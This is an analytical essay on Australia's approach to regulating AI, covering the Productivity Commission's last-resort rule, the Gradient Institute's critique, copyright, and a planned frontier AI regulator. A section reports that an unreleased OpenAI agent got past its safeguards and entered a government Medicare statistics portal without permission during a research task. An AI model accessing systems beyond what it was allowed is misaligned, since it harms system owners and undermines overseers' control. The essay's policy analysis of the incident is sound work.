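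Brennan, Gibbons and colleagues (2025), in *AI, Productivity, and Australia's Choice of Regulatory Framework*, argue that unclear regulation delays the adoption of AI. They write for e61, an economic research institute, and the Human Technology Institute. AI projects often need large investments that a firm cannot fully recover, so a firm unsure of the future rules may do better to wait. They argue that Australia's many consultations had not given a clear signal about those rules, and that leaving AI alone would not give one either, because serious harm could push a government into sudden new rules and the states might act first. New South Wales and Victoria were already reforming their laws on workplace surveillance.

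Like the Commission, Brennan and colleagues prefer technology-neutral law, and they warn that detailed AI rules date quickly. But they say existing law gives firms certainty only if regulators have enough resources, publish guidance and interpret the rules consistently. By contrast, Rosie Evans, an investigator at Australia's competition regulator, argued in March 2025 that Australia might struggle to regulate AI effectively without an enforceable AI-specific regime, according to IAPP's *Australia unveils AI policy roadmap*.

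In 2024 the department also argued that the guardrails would bring Australia's rules closer to the EU's and to laws proposed in Canada and Britain, and so lower costs for exporters. By December 2025 Canada's bill had lapsed and a private member's bill in Britain had stalled. The Productivity Commission found no consensus among the 38 members of the OECD. Places with broad AI laws produced 35% of the group's GDP, and places that had passed none produced 49%. But 23 of the 38 members have a broad law, all but one of them through the EU's AI Act. The lack of consensus weakens the case for copying Europe, but an Australian company that sells AI there has to meet European rules anyway.

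As a compromise, the Human Technology Institute suggested reforming the most important existing laws while continuing to develop the guardrails. The Commission still wanted the gap analyses to come first, but it set no date for finishing them. The last-resort rule makes new regulation less likely, but firms cannot rule out an AI-specific law until the analyses are done, and in 2026 the government started planning a regulator for frontier AI.

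### Copyright, where the Commission also advised waiting

An adviser that demanded evidence only from supporters of regulation would be biased against it. Copyright law helps show whether the Commission has this bias, because AI companies were the ones asking to change it.

Training an AI model involves copying large amounts of text, images or music, and in Australia a developer needs the copyright holder's permission. In August 2025 the Productivity Commission asked for views on an exception for text and data mining, the automated analysis of large collections of material. The exception would have let developers copy works without permission as long as the use was fair. The Commission had once recommended a broader exception for any fair use, so its support was plausible. Technology companies favoured the exception, while writers, musicians and publishers feared it would reduce their income.

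The final report advises against an exception for now. The Productivity Commission wants the government to spend three years monitoring how foreign courts limit such exceptions, what happens to creators' royalties, and whether developers start paying for material from ordinary websites. If these questions are still open after that, the government could set up an independent review.

The benefits of an exception looked small. Most training takes place overseas, where Australian copyright law does not apply, and the costs of electricity and skilled labour also influence where companies train their models. Modelling for Britain, a larger economy, predicted only £0.8 billion to £1.8 billion of extra investment from a similar change. The Commission considers forecasts of creators' losses highly uncertain, including one from a study commissioned by a music rights organisation, which predicted that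 by 2028 musicians in Australia and New Zealand would earn 23% less than they would without AI.

An exception could also stop a market from developing. AI companies already pay some large publishers, such as News Corp, for their material. They rarely pay small websites, because finding and negotiating with millions of owners would cost more than most of the content is worth to them. New software that charges AI companies automatically might solve this, but the companies would have little reason to pay if the law let them copy for free.

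The Commission therefore asked for evidence before loosening the law as well as before tightening it. But waiting for evidence on copyright keeps a strict rule on developers, while waiting on the guardrails leaves the public exposed to any harm that existing law misses. The Commission also warned that repealing a copyright exception might not undo the damage, because models trained under it would keep what they had learned. The same reasoning can support acting early against irreversible AI harms.

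## Whether the approach suits a fast-changing technology

Under the last-resort rule, the government studies AI's harms and existing law before it considers any law aimed at AI. These studies take time, so the rule works best if AI changes little before they are finished. In *Advanced AI Demands More than the Standard Regulatory Playbook* (2025), a response to the Productivity Commission's interim report, the Gradient Institute doubts that this will be true of the most capable systems. The Institute is an Australian non-profit that researches AI safety and ethics.

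### Three assumptions about AI

The Gradient Institute begins by replacing "AI" in the draft recommendations with another new technology, such as a new form of transport. This technology has fixed capabilities, scientists understand it well, and people can control it through where and how they use it. The advice to governments would still be to regulate in proportion to the risk, look for gaps in existing law first, and keep technology-specific law as a last resort.

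The Institute infers that the Commission has treated AI as an ordinary technology, and that its advice depends on three assumptions:

- AI changes gradually enough for gap analyses to keep up.
- Governments can manage the risks one use at a time.
- Policymakers, regulators and courts can understand the systems well enough to judge the risks.

The Institute accepts that these may hold for older kinds of AI, such as the models lenders have used for decades to score borrowers. It says they fail for "advanced AI", meaning the most capable general-purpose systems and the more capable ones that may follow. It cites the International AI Safety Report 2025, a review of the science, which found that future progress could be "anything from slow to extremely rapid", that people use general-purpose AI for many tasks nobody anticipated, and that developers "understand little about how their models operate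 internally". A gap analysis could therefore be out of date soon after it is finished, and could miss uses that appear later. Regulators would also struggle to assess a system that its own developer cannot explain.

The substitution proves less than it seems to, because good general advice ought to fit many technologies, and the Commission's questions can have different answers for different ones. Applied to cars, those questions support rules that apply only to vehicles. But the Institute has described the Commission's outlook fairly. In its final report, the Productivity Commission still wrote that AI has upside and downside risks "as with any new technology". The Australian Government (2026) took a similar line in its April response to a Senate inquiry, comparing AI with electricity and the internet. It also promised that established laws would remain the foundation for dealing with AI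 risks.

The three assumptions matter more than the substitution, and some are weaker than others. A slow review is a problem only where existing technology-neutral law leaves a real gap, but nobody can be sure where the gaps are until someone has looked.

The assumption about separate uses is weaker. A reviewer of medical devices can list what the devices are for, but nobody can do that for a model that writes software, gives health advice and browses the internet.

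Poor scientific understanding is a problem for both sides of the debate. A parliament that doesn't understand frontier AI will struggle to write good rules for it. The Gradient Institute seems to agree, because it did not ask for broad mandatory rules straight away. It first asked for a national body to research AI and monitor its capabilities and risks, and it also wanted the government to have powers to intervene quickly. The Institute calls the draft recommendations "fundamentally flawed", but it is closer to the Commission on immediate legislation than that phrase suggests. They disagree more about the proposed pause on mandatory guardrails, which the Institute says was based on the assumption that waiting was safe.

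### How the Commission can answer

The Commission's most useful answer to this kind of criticism is that the new AI Safety Institute will help with the reviews. A technical body inside government could supply some of the expertise that the Gradient Institute wants. The Commission also argues that few of AI's risks are wholly new. That is true of most everyday uses, but it is less reassuring about frontier AI, where a few new risks could outweigh many familiar ones. The Commission's rule still permits AI-specific law, but only after the reviews, which could be slow despite being called urgent.

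The Commission also allows for unexpected benefits in its economic analysis but makes no comparable allowance for unexpected harms in its advice on regulation. It says the long-run productivity gains could be well above its estimate of 2.3%, partly because AI may speed up science, and that the new products AI makes possible are "difficult to predict or anticipate". If unforeseen uses could push the benefits above the estimate, they could also make the harms greater than expected.

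### What two years of waiting would cost

The earlier example, an invented harm of $100 million a year, can show when delay matters. The broad rule still prevents 30% of the harm for $40 million a year, and the narrow amendment prevents 25% for $10 million a year, but this time reviewers need two years to work out the amendment. Parliament can pass the broad rule now, or wait and pass the amendment at the start of the third year. The table gives the total net benefit over three years.

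| Growth of the harm | Harm in each year | Broad rule now | Review, then amendment |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | $100m, $100m, $100m | −$30m | +$15m |
| Doubles each year | $100m, $200m, $400m | +$90m | +$90m |
| Triples each year | $100m, $300m, $900m | +$270m | +$215m |

When the harm doubles each year, it totals $700 million. The broad rule prevents $210 million of that and costs $120 million, for a net benefit of $90 million. The amendment operates only in the third year, when it prevents $100 million of harm at a cost of $10 million, so its net benefit is also $90 million. It is better to wait if the harm grows more slowly than this, and to act if it grows faster. Nobody has measured how fast AI's harms are growing in Australia, so the example cannot settle the dispute. It does show that the two sides could agree on the whole method and still disagree because they expect different rates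 of growth.

If Parliament already knew the right amendment and passed it at once, the net benefit would be $45 million, $145 million or $295 million, which is higher than under either of the other two choices in every row. Waiting is therefore hardest to defend where the remedy is already known, as with automated government decisions.

The table also assumes that Parliament keeps whatever it passes. Suppose instead that it passes the broad rule now and replaces it with the amendment after two years. If the harm doubles each year, the net benefit rises to $100 million, more than either choice in the table. If the harm never grows, the loss is only $5 million. Acting early is much less risky when a rule is easy to replace, which is a good reason to bring back the five-year review of technology-specific rules that the Commission proposed in 2024. But a rule can be hard to repeal, because companies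 that have paid to comply may want to keep it as a barrier to new rivals, and ministers may fear blame if something goes wrong after they remove it.

Rare disasters are the other omission. Suppose there is also a 1% chance each year of an accident that costs $10 billion, which adds $100 million a year to the expected harm. If the two measures reduce this risk in the same proportions as before, and the ordinary harm stays constant, the broad rule now has an expected net benefit of $60 million, against $40 million for waiting. But there is a 98% chance that no accident will happen during the two-year review, so the reviewers would probably see no sign of the largest risk. Expected value also doesn't distinguish between disasters a country can recover from and those it can't. These points don't favor the broad rule if it would do nothing to prevent the accident, and it is hard to know whether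 a rule would prevent an accident that has never happened.

### The breach of a Medicare website

On 18 June 2026 an OpenAI agent, an AI system that acts by itself to complete a task, got into the Medicare Statistics Reporting Service portal without permission. The portal is a government website that publishes figures on Australia's public health insurance scheme. The Department of the Prime Minister and Cabinet (PM&C) wrote in its *Terms of Reference* for a review of the event that an unreleased OpenAI model had been doing an internet research task when it engaged in "mis-aligned activity", meaning behaviour that conflicts with what its developer intended. According to CNA's *Australia orders government technology stocktake after AI hack* (2026), the model got past its safeguards during training.

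OpenAI did not tell the government until September. It then apologised for the breach and its slow response, as ABC News reported in *Australia to launch AI safety regulator after OpenAI's breach* (2026). Prime Minister Anthony Albanese called the direct implications "minor" but said a similar incident elsewhere might be more serious.

The general danger was already known. In its August 2025 submission *Horizon 2*, Good Ancestors, a charity concerned with humanity's long-term future, had called the next stage of the national cyber security strategy a chance to address AI risks.

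PM&C's review, which began on 24 September, was in effect a gap analysis. It covered reporting by AI companies, cooperation within government, and whether current offences, penalties and enforcement were enough to deter such incidents. The government accepted all 18 recommendations on 10 November, less than seven weeks later. This shows that a gap analysis can be quick when ministers want one, which weakens the Gradient Institute's objection about pace. However, this one began only after something had gone wrong. It also left out parts of the Commission's method. The terms of reference did not include the cost of new rules, and the government published the recommendations without the findings behind them. Albanese suggested that the findings were withheld for national security reasons.

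As part of the remedy, the government told departments to urgently review the security of their outdated computer systems. This step was unrelated to AI law and would also help against human hackers.

### The planned regulator for frontier AI

When Albanese accepted the recommendations, he also announced a regulator that would enforce mandatory standards on every frontier AI company that wants to operate in Australia. The companies would have to keep their models secure throughout development and deployment, identify and manage serious risks, and quickly report incidents such as misaligned behaviour. Information Age's *Australia plots AI crackdown after OpenAI's Medicare breach* (2026) adds that the AI Safety Institute would independently assess models, and that the regulator could penalise companies that refused an assessment.

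None of this is law yet. The published review creates no new duty, according to EconoTimes' *Australia Accepts 18 AI Review Recommendations on Cyber Risks* (2026). Its third recommendation, quoted in Bot Mutiny's *Australia AI Incident Reporting After OpenAI Medicare Breach* (2026), is only to "consider" mandatory reporting within a set time. Mills (2026), in *AI Safety Obligations Mandated for Frontier Developers*, expects legislation in early 2027. The government has not said how large the penalties would be.

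The government is also considering criminal law. The review suggested a "failure to prevent" offence for a company that develops a harmful AI model and does not take reasonable steps to stop the harm.

The breach made these plans more urgent, but the government had already begun to act. PM&C's terms of reference mention that the government was developing AI standards. Parliament had set up a Joint Select Committee on Artificial Intelligence on 20 August, according to *From patchwork to playbook* (Webb, Newcomb and colleagues, 2026). OpenAI disclosed the breach the following month.

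The committee, which had members from both major parties, sent Albanese early advice on 12 October. It wanted independent experts inside leading AI companies to report on safety, according to Xinhua's *Australian inquiry calls for independent safety checks of AI companies* (2026). It also wanted companies to give security agencies early access to new models as a condition of training them in Australia.

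The committee's final report followed in November with more than 40 recommendations, according to Dynamic Business' *Parliament wants Australia to go its own way on AI*. Telecompaper's *Australian AI committee backs data centre investment and local compute* reports that the committee supported building data centres and training frontier models in Australia, but with conditions on the companies that do so.

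### Whether the regulator fits the last-resort rule

Some parts of the plan, but not all, support the defence that the Commission's method worked. In those parts, an incident exposed a gap, the government reviewed the law, and AI-specific regulation followed because no other response would have been adequate.

It is unclear whether the breach broke any Australian law, and Albanese did not directly answer when a reporter asked whether that was why OpenAI had avoided charges. The difficulty may be that nobody at OpenAI intended the agent to break in. Tony Burke, the minister for home affairs and cybersecurity, said companies should never be able to argue that "someone didn't know the computer was loaded". Parliament could fix this with a technology-neutral offence that covers anyone who fails to take reasonable steps to stop their software from breaking into other people's computers. Under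 the Commission's rule, Parliament should try that before it writes an offence for AI developers alone.

Parliament could also deal with the three months of silence through a technology-neutral law that requires anyone who learns that their software has entered a computer without permission to tell the owner promptly. That law would have covered the Medicare breach whether or not the software used AI.

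A duty to report misaligned behaviour that has not yet hurt anyone is much harder to write in technology-neutral terms. If every software company had to report whenever a program did something its makers did not intend, the regulator would receive more reports of ordinary bugs than it could handle. Independent tests of dangerous capabilities also make little sense for accounting software. For these duties, AI-specific law probably passes the last-resort test, for much the same reasons as the car design rules.

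The wording of the Commission's rule is still a problem. Recommendation 1.2 allows AI-specific law only for particular "use cases" of AI, whereas the planned regulator would supervise companies because of the models they build. In June nobody in Australia was using the model that entered the portal, so a review of each Australian use of AI could easily have missed it, as the Gradient Institute's argument implies. The Commission could adjust its rule to allow laws on frontier development without abandoning its reasons for the rule, since such laws would bind only a few companies.

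The government still has to decide which models count as frontier AI. Its documents define the term as the most sophisticated models at the cutting edge, which is too vague for a company to know whether it must comply. The government also risks acting too hastily. Danielle Wood, who chairs the Commission, wrote in Climate Control News' *Red tape warning* (2026) that governments face "immense and immediate pressure" to respond when something goes wrong. She was referring to regulation in general, not to the planned regulator.

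### Whether waiting caused the problem

Critics can read the same events as showing the harm of waiting for a gap in the law to appear before regulating. Australia had dropped the guardrails six months before the breach and had no new AI-specific duties to replace them. The gaps in the law became clear when the first failure occurred.

The guardrails might not have prevented the breach. They might not have applied to an unreleased model that an American company was still training, and they might not have been in force by then. Mills notes that privacy rules from a 2024 Act do not take effect until 10 December 2026, so a guardrails law passed in 2025 could have had a similar delay.

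The critics' better argument is that Australia was lucky to learn about a gap in its law with so little harm. The agent entered a site that held statistics, and the information it took has since become public. If a government waits for incidents to reveal gaps, it has no control over how harmful the first one is.

The government may not hear about the first serious incident. For about three months, OpenAI had evidence that bore directly on Australian law and the government did not have it, so even a perfect gap analysis in July would have missed it. A duty to report serious incidents would help the Commission's method by giving reviewers the evidence they are supposed to wait for. It would also cost much less than the full set of guardrails. Jason Kwon, OpenAI's chief strategy officer, told the parliamentary committee that the company would support such a duty.

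Reports help only if officials can act on them. Information Age's *Inside OpenAI's Medicare breach* (2026) describes emails and texts that show delays in Canberra as well. The planned regulator will also need staff who can judge what a company tells them about its models. Prins Ralson, chief executive of the Australian Computer Society, which represents technology workers, asked about the government's announcement, "Where are those people in the plan?"
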